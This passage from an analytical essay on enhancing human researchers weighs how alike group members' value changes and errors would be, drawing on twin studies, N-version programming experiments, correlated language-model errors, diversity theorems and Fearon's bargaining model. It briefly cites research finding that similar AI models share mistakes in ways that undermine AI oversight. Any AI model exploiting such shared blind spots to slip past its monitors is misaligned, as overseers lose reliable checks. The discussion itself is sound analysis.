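The analogy with Parkinson's patients is loose in other respects. They averaged 62 years old and had a disease that destroys dopamine cells. An impulse control disorder is also closer to losing self-control than to acquiring new aims, because the person fails to resist an urge and may still disapprove of what she does. However, the effect may not be limited to patients. Kalinderi and colleagues cite an experiment on 200 healthy people in which carriers of one dopamine-receptor variant became more inclined to gamble after a dose of levodopa, another Parkinson's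 drug.

### Shared genes and upbringing

Twins are the best available check on whether very similar people will always change together, as a sponsor who builds a uniform group might assume. In 2005 the political scientists John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing compared American twins' answers to 28 political questions. On an overall scale of conservatism, identical twins had a correlation of about 0.65 and fraternal twins a little over 0.4. On single questions, identical twins averaged nearer 0.5. Twin studies of personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition or achievement, tend to find weaker correlations, often between 0.25 and 0.5.

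A sponsor wants to know how alike identical twins are, whatever the cause. Their political views are very similar but not identical, and some of the remaining difference is measurement error, since people answer the same question differently on different days. Critics of twin studies say that researchers give genes too much credit because parents and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, but that dispute is about the cause of the similarity and matters little here.

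But twin correlations describe the attitudes people already have, and the sponsors need to know how those attitudes would change. Two sisters may agree about politics for forty years, then diverge when one has a stroke that alters her personality. Strangers who disagree about everything can still change in the same way if they take the same treatment. A twin correlation also measures how similar twins are relative to how much opinion varies in the population, so values that nearly everyone holds hardly affect it. The twins' correlation on conservatism might stay at 0.65 even if a treatment removed everybody's reluctance to kill.

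A correlation of 0.65 is probably too low as a starting point for copies of one person, because copies would share memories as well as genes. It could be too high or too low for unrelated people who share a treatment. Its main use is to show that a group's uniformity isn't enough reason to assume a correlation of 1.

Shared genes may matter more for how people respond to a treatment than for what they believe. According to twin research cited in the exome study, genes account for 40–60% of the variation in pathological gambling. If the physicist and the trial lawyer from the earlier example were identical twins, both might be unusually vulnerable to the same drug despite their different aims.

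### The same selection test

People chosen by the same test can share a weakness that it doesn't detect. Suppose that 10% of applicants behave well mainly because they need other people's approval, and would change once they had no equals whose approval mattered. They are good at interviews, so they pass the test at three times the rate of other applicants and make up 25% of the people chosen. Recruiting from thirty countries might not lower that share, and choosing more people with the same test wouldn't lower it either.

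More interviewers would help if the errors were random, for instance because one interviewer had a bad morning, but not if every interviewer looked for the same wrong thing. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) makes a similar distinction for computer programs that learn from examples. Some errors come from random choices in the learning process, and running it again can fix them. Others come from a gap in the examples, and every run on the same examples is likely to fail on the same cases.

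If one qualified applicant in a thousand belongs to an unusual group, and several programs learn from the same thousand past cases, there is a 37% chance that those cases include nobody from the group. All the programs may then reject its members. With five thousand independent cases, the chance falls to 0.7%. Sponsors of enhancement have a harder problem, because records of ordinary people, however many there are, include nobody who was far cleverer than everyone around them.

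Shared blind spots may also make faults harder to detect. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight versions of a program in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several versions fail together. They suggest that people who design tests tend to overlook the same things as people who write programs. Similarly, a panel of altruistic mathematicians who choose other altruistic mathematicians could overlook the same things as the people they choose.

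Varying the selectors and their methods addresses shared blind spots in selection more directly than varying the candidates does. One selector might talk to former employees, another might read ten years of financial records, and a third might watch how the candidate behaves when she loses an argument. Each method misses something, but probably not the same thing. If each selector fills some of the places alone, no one selector's blind spot affects the whole group. If all of them must approve every candidate, each person chosen is probably safer, but flaws they all overlook still get through.

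### The same institution and peers

People who work together for years pick up each other's opinions. Enhanced people might do this more than most, since few outsiders could follow their reasoning and the institution would control much of what they read and whom they met. Choosing people of different nationalities therefore offers limited protection against the members growing more alike.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two ways that groups of AI agents fail together. Agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs without any contact, and agents that communicate can reinforce one another's errors when they should be checking them. Among people, separate workplaces, employers and friends would reduce the second problem but not the first. An old experiment with programmers suggests that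 people can make the same mistakes even when they work independently.

The experiment tested N-version programming, an idea that The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates to 1978. Several programmers write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority's answer is used. Engineers had borrowed the idea from hardware, where parts tend to wear out independently. Design faults may not be independent, because two designers can make the same mistake.

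For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked students at two universities to write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss it with one another. The 27 finished programs each passed 200 test cases and then ran on a million more. The researchers compared every answer with that of a separate program they trusted.

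Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed in only 0.07% of cases. But more than one program failed in 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. The students had apparently not copied from each other. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

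The students had fairly mixed backgrounds. Those who already had degrees had studied subjects including mathematics, astronomy, biology and management science, and work experience ranged from none to more than ten years. Their programs still didn't fail independently. The mixture may have helped a little, but nobody can tell from the published results, because the researchers kept individual backgrounds separate from individual programs to protect the students' identities.

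Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students objected that the experiment had used a casual classroom process. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) describes proper practice as including rules to isolate the teams and explicit requirements for diversity. His group at UCLA had written six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults the group removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

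Knight and Leveson replied that programs did not need identical faults to fail together. Programs with quite different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, had failed on the same inputs, and the UCLA project had not tested for that. A NASA-led team had also written twenty programs at four universities, using methods close to those at UCLA, and it too rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on this question. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) added that small differences in how programmers worked would probably do little to reduce shared failures.

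Voting is still useful. The table uses failure rates from Knight and Leveson's reply, and its last column shows what three equally reliable, independent programs would achieve.

| Experiment | One program fails | Three-program system fails | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.07% | 0.004% | 0.00015% |
| NASA | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.011% |
| Kelly, UCLA | 27% | 20% | 18% |

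In the first experiment, voting made failure about eighteen times rarer. This was a large gain, but if the programs had failed independently, voting would have made failure nearly five hundred times rarer. In John Kelly's UCLA experiment, voting hardly helped, mainly because each program was so unreliable. Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose.

The correlation between two programs' failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment works out to only about 0.02. Because failures were so rare, even that made programs fail together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. With three people who each have a 10% risk of diverging, a correlation of 0.02 would raise the chance that most of them diverge only from 2.8% to about 3.2%. So sponsors should worry about a slight correlation if they believe divergence is extremely rare, but can ignore it if they fear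 a 10% risk.

The programming evidence is more relevant to cognitive enhancement than the Parkinson's evidence in one way, since it comes from healthy, capable people doing difficult intellectual work. But the students made honest mistakes, and their values did not change. The experiment supports the claim that isolated people can make the same reasoning errors, which might include an error about what they ought to do. It does not estimate how often they would come to want the same new thing.

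### The same persuasive argument

An argument can spread among people who share no treatment, selector or workplace. If one enhanced researcher finds what looks like a proof that she has no duty to obey sponsors who cannot understand her work, her colleagues on other continents can read it the same day, and they are clever enough to follow every step. A larger group may make this more likely, because only one member has to find such an argument before the rest can read it.

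Differences in values or ways of thinking could break this link, but working in separate offices or having different nationalities won't help much. Someone who believes that promises are binding whatever the consequences will reject an argument that considers only consequences, though a different argument might persuade her. A lawyer who has spent twenty years watching clever cases collapse may refuse to act on any proof until it has withstood a few years of criticism.

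Some of these arguments may be right. If people who began with different values all accept the same conclusion, their agreement is usually some evidence for it. That evidence is weaker if capable minds tend to accept the same wrong answers, and research on language models suggests that AI systems, at least, often do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in a set of 349 models, compared with 13% by chance. In a set of 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, these results are 0.34 and 0.40. They cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they can't simply replace the correlation between two people's chances of diverging.

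When two models both got a question wrong, they were only slightly more likely to choose the same answer if the same company had made them. Other things equal, the difference was about 7 percentage points in the larger set and 2 points in the smaller one. A Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

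More accurate models agreed with each other more. In the smaller set, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It would be alarming if the same were true of enhanced people. But the pattern could also arise because accurate models get the easy questions right, so more of their errors fall on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer.

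Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each used a language model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If twenty employers chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, which is roughly what would happen with only five or six independent employers. Some of the agreement between models was presumably justified, since some applicants were unsuited to the job, so the 20% figure doesn't reflect shared error alone.

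In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) investigated which differences between models do make their failures more independent. They asked 38 models 100 open-ended questions, fifty times each. They then measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together, because texts that share patterns compress better as a pair. They also removed the part of the result that came from how often each model used particular characters.

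Pairs of models whose answers shared fewer patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on ten tests. The rank correlation between difference in pattern and shared error was −0.216, after controlling for the models' ability and for differences in what their answers meant. With ability held constant, differences in meaning alone barely predicted shared error. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared error averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among those with the least similar, so even the most different models failed together more often than chance. The effect is modest, and Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

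If people resemble models in this respect, interviewing candidates about their opinions would be a poor way to test whether their errors are independent. Two candidates can use the same habits of reasoning to reach opposite conclusions about animal rights, and later make the same mistake about something else. But it is very uncertain that people do resemble models here, because language models learn from heavily overlapping text and many are derived from one another. People read some of the same books but have separate bodies and childhoods, so their errors may well be more independent.

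### What correlation to assume

The correlation is unlikely to be 0 in any group that shares a treatment, or 1 even in identical twins. For people with varied values and ways of thinking who share one treatment, one selection test and one institution, roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seems reasonable. The lower end is close to the correlation implied by the Parkinson's figures and to what Tieman and Markou found among models. The upper end allows for several links acting at once. For a group chosen to resemble one trusted person, 0.3 to 0.7 seems more reasonable. If the varied group also had separate treatments, selectors and institutions, the correlation might fall below 0.1.

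These ranges are judgements, and somebody who thinks a serious common side effect is likely should use higher correlations. Such a side effect could raise the correlation to 0.6 or above in any group that shares a treatment. The effective number of independent people in a group of five is 3.6 at a correlation of 0.1, 1.9 at 0.4 and 1.3 at 0.7. A majority vote of five people, each with a 10% risk, is safer than one person with a 5% risk only if the correlation is below 0.46. The varied group's whole range is below that threshold, but the uniform group may be above it.

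A first programme would do little to narrow the ranges. If all twenty members take the same treatment and keep their values, the sponsors have seen only one treatment turn out well. To estimate how often treatments go badly, they would need many programmes with different treatments. Software engineers face a milder version of this problem, because they can run a program a million times. Even so, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent where they have to be extremely rare.

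Nationality and profession are weak guides to whether people will change in the same way. They may correlate with differences that matter, such as what people have read or whom they trust. But candidates who differ in both can still take the same drug, pass the same interview and believe the same proof. A better check would be to give candidates hard problems with known answers and see whether they make the same mistakes. That would reveal something about shared errors of reasoning before anyone was enhanced, but very little about how a treatment would change what they want.

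## Whether varied thinking improves a group's judgement

Variety can stop a group's members from all changing in the same way. It might also help even when nobody's values change, because people who think differently may reach better answers together than people who think alike. Sponsors who want enhanced researchers to solve a very hard problem might accept some extra risk for that benefit.

### Averages of different guesses

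In 1995 Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby, who worked on neural networks, showed exactly how much differences among a group's answers reduce the error of their average. The squared error of the group's average equals the mean of its members' squared errors minus the spread of their answers. The spread is the average squared distance between each answer and the group's average.

In the proof, a member's error is the distance from her answer to the group's average plus the distance from that average to the truth. Squaring this sum gives the two squared distances plus twice the product of the distances. Across the group, these products add up to zero, because distances from an average cancel out when those below it count as negative. The mean individual squared error is therefore the spread plus the group's squared error, and subtracting the spread gives the result.

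Suppose that three people guess a quantity whose true value is 10.

| Guesses | Average | Mean squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 9, 15 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 12, 13, 17 | 14 | 20.67 | 4.67 | 16 |
| 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 12, 13, 21 | 15.33 | 44.67 | 16.22 | 28.44 |
| 5, 12, 13 | 10 | 12.67 | 12.67 | 0 |

If the correct answer is 10, the errors of people who guess 6, 9 and 15 cancel when their guesses are averaged. People who guess 12, 13 and 17 are all too high, and averaging cannot remove the error they share. Their average is 14, which has a squared error of 16, four times that of three copies of the person who guesses 12.

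Since the spread is never negative, the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the average squared error of the individual guesses. Sponsors who cannot tell which of three candidates has the best judgement should therefore use all three and average their guesses. With guesses of 12, 13 and 17, picking one person at random gives an expected squared error of 20.67, compared with 16 for the average. If the sponsors know who the best guesser is, they do better in this example to rely on her alone.

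In the preface to his book *The Difference*, the social scientist Scott Page calls it a mathematical truth that "collective ability equals individual ability plus diversity". Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in the equation. The slogan can mislead because a group doesn't always improve when its members differ more, as the last two rows of the table show. Replacing the guess of 17 with 21 more than triples the spread, but the group's error rises from 16 to 28 because the mean individual error rises by more than the spread does. Replacing it with 5 removes the group's error entirely, even though 5 is a worse guess than 12 or 13. A new member helps if her errors offset those of the others, and the size of her disagreement doesn't show whether they do.

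### The claim that diversity beats ability

Many problems require a search instead of an average. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated a search over 2,000 points on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver is a small program with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the points at those distances ahead, moves if it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps improves the result. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one stopped, and the search ends when no solver can find a higher value.

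With step lengths of up to 12, a group of the ten best solvers averaged 92.6, and a group of ten chosen at random averaged 94.5. With steps of up to 20, the figures were 93.5 and 96.1. The best solvers were similar to one another, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which makes these assumptions:

- All solvers rank the possible solutions in the same way, and one solution is best.
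- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Whenever a solution falls short of the best, at least one solver in the pool can change it.
- One solver performs better on average than any other.
- A group gets stuck only where every member is stuck.

According to Hong and Page's theorem, if solvers are drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, then for some group size a random group will beat an equally large group of the top performers from a much bigger draw. The random group wins because, if it is large enough, it almost certainly includes someone who can help at each point. The bigger draw contains so many copies of the single best solver that the top performers are all copies of it, and they fail wherever it fails. Hong and Page say the top performers are identical because this version of the theorem is simplified,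 and that in the general version they are only similar.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem was false as stated because it allowed two solutions to have the same value. One solver might then move the group from the first solution to the second, and another might move it back, so the answer would keep changing without improving. The theorem holds if no two solutions have the same value, but Thompson argued that this version has almost no content.

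She illustrated this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty results from 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be the best solver. The theorem's assumptions imply that all six together always succeed and that the best one alone sometimes fails, so it follows immediately that the random group does better. Page had applied the theorem to hiring two hundred people from a pool of thousands, but an employer cannot hire the same applicant more than once.

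Thompson reran the simulation too, and random groups again beat the best solvers. But groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about, rather than those of diversity.

Daniel Kuehn (2017) and Daniel Singer (2019) defended Hong and Page. Singer argued that diversity does explain the result and that the dispute depends on how one measures diversity. Hong and Page's measure compares two solvers' steps position by position. It therefore treats a solver with steps 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from one with steps 9, 5 and 6, although both use the same three steps.

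Thompson's example groups support Singer. Her ten best solvers use only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths, and three of them use the same steps (6, 10 and 17) in different orders. Her ten random solvers use 19 of the 20. Yet the gap is small on Hong and Page's measure, at 120 points against 131. A group could score the maximum of 135 with only 10 step lengths, so it isn't surprising that such groups can do badly.

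Singer's reply concerns the simulation, so the theorem remains open to criticism. Romaniega derives the theorem's main conclusion from its assumptions in a few lines, without using probability. He also shows that the assumptions have odd consequences. A large enough random group always finds the best solution and agrees on it unanimously, while a million copies of one brilliant person do no better than one. Real copies could at least divide up the work. He proves an opposite theorem, in which ability beats diversity, from assumptions he considers more plausible, but he doesn't think we can learn much about society from either theorem. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when.

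The critics are right that the theorem cannot guide recruitment. The simulation still supports a more modest point, that a person with a different method can help a group more than another excellent person with the same one. Page, in *Making the Difference*, says that problem solvers gain by combining their tools, so that one person's half-finished answer becomes another's starting point. Page distinguishes this from "portfolio effects", the benefit an investor gets by holding many different shares.

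Two features of the simulation limit what sponsors can conclude from it. First, the solvers had nearly equal ability. In a run that Hong and Page describe, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing at random lowered the group's average ability very little. Real candidates for enhancement might differ much more. Second, the solvers recognised every improvement as soon as one of them found it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that alignment researchers cannot tell a real solution from an idea that feels like one, a varied group might find the right answer and then discard it.

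### Evidence from working teams

Lukas Wallrich and colleagues (2024), in *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*, pooled the results of several hundred studies. They looked separately at demographic diversity (such as differences in age or ethnicity), job-related diversity (such as differences in training or role) and cognitive diversity. All three were positively related to performance, with correlations below 0.1. The correlations were somewhat stronger for complex tasks and for work that needed creativity.

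A correlation of 0.1 is very small. If diversity and performance were both normally distributed, about 53% of the more diverse half of teams would be in the better-performing half, compared with 50% if there were no link. The average may hide larger effects that cancel out, since variety can bring both useful ideas and misunderstanding or conflict. Most of these teams did ordinary jobs, and managers didn't choose their members at random. On this evidence, sponsors have little reason to expect a large gain from diversity alone, though the gain could be larger for unusually hard research.

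Experiments with language models allow closer control. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared teams built from one or several types of model and counted the different answers members gave before any discussion. Mixing types increased the average gain from working together, but only because it produced more distinct first answers, and it made no further difference once the researchers held that number constant. When no member started with the right answer, teams whose first answers differed more also gained more, and human groups showed the same pattern. If the same is true of enhanced people, sponsors should look at the answers candidates give on their own and pay less attention to where the candidates come from.

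*The Interaction Tax* (2026) found that every team made of copies of one AI model scored zero on at least one task, while a team of three different models never did. The mixed team's overall score was only comparable to that of the best single-model team, so its advantage was in covering more kinds of task. Its diversity collapsed within one round when its members showed one another their full solutions. A group of enhanced people might lose less diversity, since people can be stubborn about their own ideas, but asking each of them to write down an answer before the first meeting would be an easy precaution.

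### Whether enhancement would make people think alike

Some bioethicists worry that enhancement could reduce the variety that groups need. In *Great minds think different*, Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019) imagine parents who can influence a child's personality. Extraverts tend to be a little happier than introverts and do better in many professions, so parents who want the best for their child might choose extraversion. But introverts are often good at working through problems alone, and if so many parents made this reasonable choice that society had very few introverts, everyone could be worse off. Anomaly and colleagues give the example of Apple, which needed both the introverted engineer Steve Wozniak and the extraverted showman Steve Jobs.

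Some useful traits may also be incompatible. People who are worse at ignoring irrelevant information tend to do better on tests of creativity. If so, no single child could have the best of both traits, and a population would need people of each kind.

Gyngell and Douglas, in *Selecting Against Disability*, fear that losing some ways of thinking could leave future generations less able to foresee and prevent catastrophes. They discuss Asperger's syndrome, associated with close attention to detail and scientific skill, and dyslexia, associated with innovative problem solving. They think this gives governments some reason to limit embryo selection against such conditions, but take no firm stand on whether it is strong enough. They admit that few researchers have tried to measure the benefit, for instance by testing whether teams with dyslexic members solve problems better.

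Both papers rely on general claims about groups that need qualifying. Anomaly and colleagues cite Hong and Page for the value of cognitive diversity. Gyngell and Douglas write that more diverse groups generally make more accurate predictions, but Krogh and Vedelsby's equation supports this only if the added diversity does not come with larger individual errors. However, the concern about catastrophes does not depend on either claim. If only people with a rare way of thinking would notice a certain danger, losing that way of thinking could be very harmful, even if it adds nothing in most years.

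Sparrow replies in *Unraveling the Human Tapestry* that gene editing threatens valuable kinds of diversity less than critics often fear. Where the threat is real, he thinks limits on editing may be reasonable if they don't sacrifice any individual's welfare too much. Anomaly and colleagues themselves want only a few simple rules. They expect that if one kind of mind became scarce, people who had it would be in demand, so some parents would choose it.

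There are good reasons to side with Sparrow about the general population. Parents want different things for their children, many want children who resemble them in some way, and some would refuse to choose a personality at all. Two unrelated people differ at millions of places in their genomes, and even ambitious editing might change only hundreds. If every couple instead selected the best of ten embryos, using a score that accounts for 19% of the variance in ability between siblings, the differences in ability that arise within families would shrink by only about 6%, measured by their standard deviation. Scores for personality are much weaker, so selection would reduce differences in personality even less.

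An enhancement programme could reduce variety more than parents would, because one sponsor might apply the same score and the same idea of a good researcher to every member. The programme could also correct this more easily, because a sponsor who notices that all twenty candidates approach problems the same way can replace some of them, whereas nobody can make a similar correction to the choices of a country's parents.

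### A defence of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend using one algorithm for all decisions of a certain type, such as hiring. Critics say that if every employer uses the same algorithm, some people will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whichever algorithms employers use. They give more weight to the objection that a monoculture makes poorer use of information.

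One version of this objection is that many separate judgements contain more information than one. Hedden and Raghavan agree, but point out that a single algorithm can combine those judgements. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates whose quality each firm could only estimate. An algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates made the best choices, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a shared algorithm with only one estimate per candidate did worst.

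The other version concerns exploration, which means trying options that do not currently look best to learn about them. Hedden and Raghavan call this objection "perhaps the most compelling". In their simulation, people choose one after another between two options with unknown success rates. Everyone starts with the same few trial results and picks whichever option has done better so far. In the monoculture, each person sees all the earlier results, while in the alternative, people are split into groups and see only their own group's results.

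If the better option happens to do badly early on, everyone in the monoculture abandons it, and nobody collects the results that would correct the mistake. Separate groups are less likely to all be misled in this way. After 1,000 choices, the combined results identified the better option more often when the groups were separate. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that this advantage holds in general if the process runs long enough.

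Research can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a promising approach to alignment has a 40% chance of giving a disappointing result each time someone tries it, and researchers drop an approach if its first three results disappoint. A group that shares every result and reacts as one person will drop this approach 6.4% of the time. Five separate groups will all drop it about one time in a million, if their results are independent.

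This example does not require the researchers to think differently. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulation of two options, everyone follows the same rule, and the gain comes only from keeping the groups separate. Five teams of very similar people could get much the same benefit if they worked apart and did not compare early results. Differences in thinking help when all the teams see the same evidence, because some people will be less discouraged by it than others.

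Hedden and Raghavan also say that a monoculture can explore by deliberately trying unpromising options, as Google and Netflix do, and that even a little randomness can be enough. In a further simulation, with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms beat an ordinary shared one. A shared algorithm that began with everyone's information made the best choices, and it revealed which candidates were best about as well as the separate ones did. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that such pooling is always practical, because somebody must first produce the separate judgements.

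A sponsor who prefers to enhance one trusted person could borrow this idea by having her collect independent opinions from fifty very different advisers and weigh them herself. This might capture much of the benefit of varied thinking without enhancing anyone else, though it would work less well on problems her advisers could not follow. Hedden and Raghavan measure only how accurate decisions are, so their defence offers no protection if her aims diverge from her sponsor's and she uses excellent advice to pursue the wrong ones.

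### From facts to values

The case for averaging assumes that the question has a correct answer. In the example of the three guessers, the true value was 10. If three people say that 6%, 9% and 15% of a budget should go to animal welfare, it is much less clear what it would mean for their average to be correct.

Hong and Page avoid this difficulty by assuming that all solvers value solutions in the same way. The solvers can disagree about how to reach a good engine design, but they agree on what makes an engine good. The result therefore does not apply to groups whose members want different things.

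Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, 10% might be the correct share, and people with different moral views might make errors that partly cancel, but only if those errors fall on both sides of the truth. If human evolution or a common culture biases everyone in the same direction, even a very diverse group of humans may be like the guessers who said 12, 13 and 17. Engineers can test a bridge, and forecasters can wait for the event, but nobody has an agreed list of moral answers that would show whether people's errors cancel.

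Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this kind. Many still think a person can be mistaken about her values, for instance because she reasoned badly or would change her mind if she knew more. Other people's arguments can help her find such mistakes. But if three people have thought carefully and still want different things, an anti-realist has no reason to treat their differences as errors that an average could remove. Averaging what they want produces a compromise, which may be fair or help keep the peace.

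The compromise of 10% has an average squared distance of 14 from what the three people want. Any other figure is further away; choosing 9%, for example, raises the average to 15. This 14 is the spread, which a realist subtracts from the individual errors because it measures how much error the group can cancel. For an anti-realist, it measures how far people remain from what they want after the best available compromise. Some values do not allow a compromise at all. For example, a wish to preserve existing religions cannot be averaged with a wish to end them.

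Sponsors can avoid this dispute by using their own aims as the standard, as the definition of value divergence does. Variety in values then has no advantage at the start. Three people who fully share the sponsors' aims have no error and no spread, while the errors of three who disagree with the sponsors in different directions can at best cancel out. Variety in thinking is still useful, because many apparent disputes about values are partly about facts. Two researchers who disagree about whether to run a dangerous experiment may care equally about human lives and differ only over whether the safeguards will work.

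That approach assumes that the sponsors' aims are good. A group that fully shares those aims is unlikely to notice if they are mistaken, and someone who disagrees may be the only person to raise the possibility. Anomaly and colleagues accept that some moral diversity can help a society solve its problems, but warn that radical differences in values tend to undermine trust and cooperation. Sponsors who doubt their own aims therefore have some reason to include people who disagree with them, provided the group can still work together.

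## Whether differing values produce rival factions

A group can benefit from members who disagree about what matters only if it holds together. Critics of diverse groups expect it to split into factions, meaning sets of members who share aims and act together against the others. Their argument has three steps:

- People with different values want different things.
- Enhancement gives each of them more power to get what she wants.
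- A group whose members differ in values will therefore end up fighting.

Fighting in a research group need not involve violence. Members could withhold results, sabotage experiments, get rivals expelled or cut off their treatment.

People with different values often want different things, but those things may not conflict. A researcher who wants existing religions to survive and one who wants factory farming to end can both succeed, and each might help the other in return for support. If both sides gain power equally, neither gains an advantage. Each has more ways to hurt the other, but that also gives both a reason to avoid a fight. When their aims do conflict, both sides can usually lose less by making a deal than by fighting.

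### Why rivals usually do better to make a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight, given that war is costly for both sides. Suppose two states must divide $100. Either can instead start a war that costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Each side's expected gain from war is $30 (0.5 × $100 − $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

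More generally, let the stakes be worth 1, let p be side A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of fighting to sides A and B. Both prefer peace if A's share lies between p − a and p + b, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, so some deal is always better for both sides than fighting, however strongly they disagree about who deserves the money. To explain a war, Fearon therefore looks for what stops the sides from reaching or keeping such a deal.

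His result assumes that each side values half of the stakes at least half as much as the whole, which is not true of everyone. If half a victory is worth only $20 to each side, and an even chance of winning everything is worth $30 after the costs of war, both would rather fight than share. So the kind of values people hold may matter more than how far apart those values are. Two people with opposite but moderate aims can compromise, which is much harder for two people who each think anything short of complete success is nearly worthless.

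### Which obstacles enhancement would make worse

Rivals can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both because each has private information about its own strength. If both sides in the $100 example are sure of winning, each expects $80 from war, and no split gives both that much. With these costs, a deal is still possible when the sides are less overconfident, as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 140%.

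Rivals could correct their errors by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, or to hide it and keep the advantage of surprise. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese knew much more about how good their army had become. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army, and revealing the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

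Enhancement could reduce this problem, since better reasoners should make fewer honest mistakes about who would win. But it would also make rivals' ability a new kind of secret, because no test measures ability that high and an enhanced person could deliberately do badly on existing tests. Rivals would have to guess at each other's strength.

The inability to commit to a deal is more worrying, because it can cause a fight even when the two sides know everything about each other. Fearon's model of a shift in power shows how. Suppose, for illustration, that two factions share a budget of $100 million a year. Both value next year's money at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth $1 billion today. A fight would cost each side $100 million and give the winner the whole budget permanently. The factions are equally strong now, so fighting immediately is worth $400 million to each. But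 one of them is about to receive a better treatment that will raise its chance of winning to 80% from next year on.

The stronger faction will then be able to demand 90% of the budget, because its rival would do no better by fighting. The most it can offer in compensation is this year's entire budget. The weaker faction would then get $100 million now and $10 million a year afterwards, worth $190 million in total, so it does better to attack at once. Both would prefer to share the budget equally for ever, which is worth $500 million to each, but they know the stronger faction would have no reason to keep that promise next year. Fearon points out that the weaker side fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

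If the same rise from 50% to 80% took five years, at six points a year, the factions could stay at peace. The rising faction would have to give up most of the budget while it was gaining strength, starting with 94% in the first year, but that would be enough to keep its rival from attacking. This is a further reason for the slow enhancement that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. It is also a drawback of treating two people first and watching them for side effects. If both belong to the same camp, the precaution creates a gap that gives the other camp a reason to act early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, makes a similar argument about states and describes a significant risk of war in the period before one of them builds a superintelligent AI.

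Deals are also hard to keep when whoever strikes first has a large advantage. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In the $100 example, if whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time, attacking first is worth $55 to each side, and no split of $100 gives both that much. If the first attacker wins 65% of the time, only splits between $45 and $55 are stable. Cleverer people might find more ways to win by surprise, such as locking their rivals out of the computers. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves, but thinks they make other obstacles harder to overcome by narrowing the range of workable deals.

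Both commitment problems arise because nobody can enforce an agreement. States have no authority above them, whereas a research group has sponsors who control the money, the building and the treatments. The sponsors could hold two camps to an equal split, at least until the members became too capable to supervise. In Fearon's model, the rising side may also gain by transferring some of the sources of its power to its rival, since this can save it from attack. An enhanced faction could do this by sharing its treatment.

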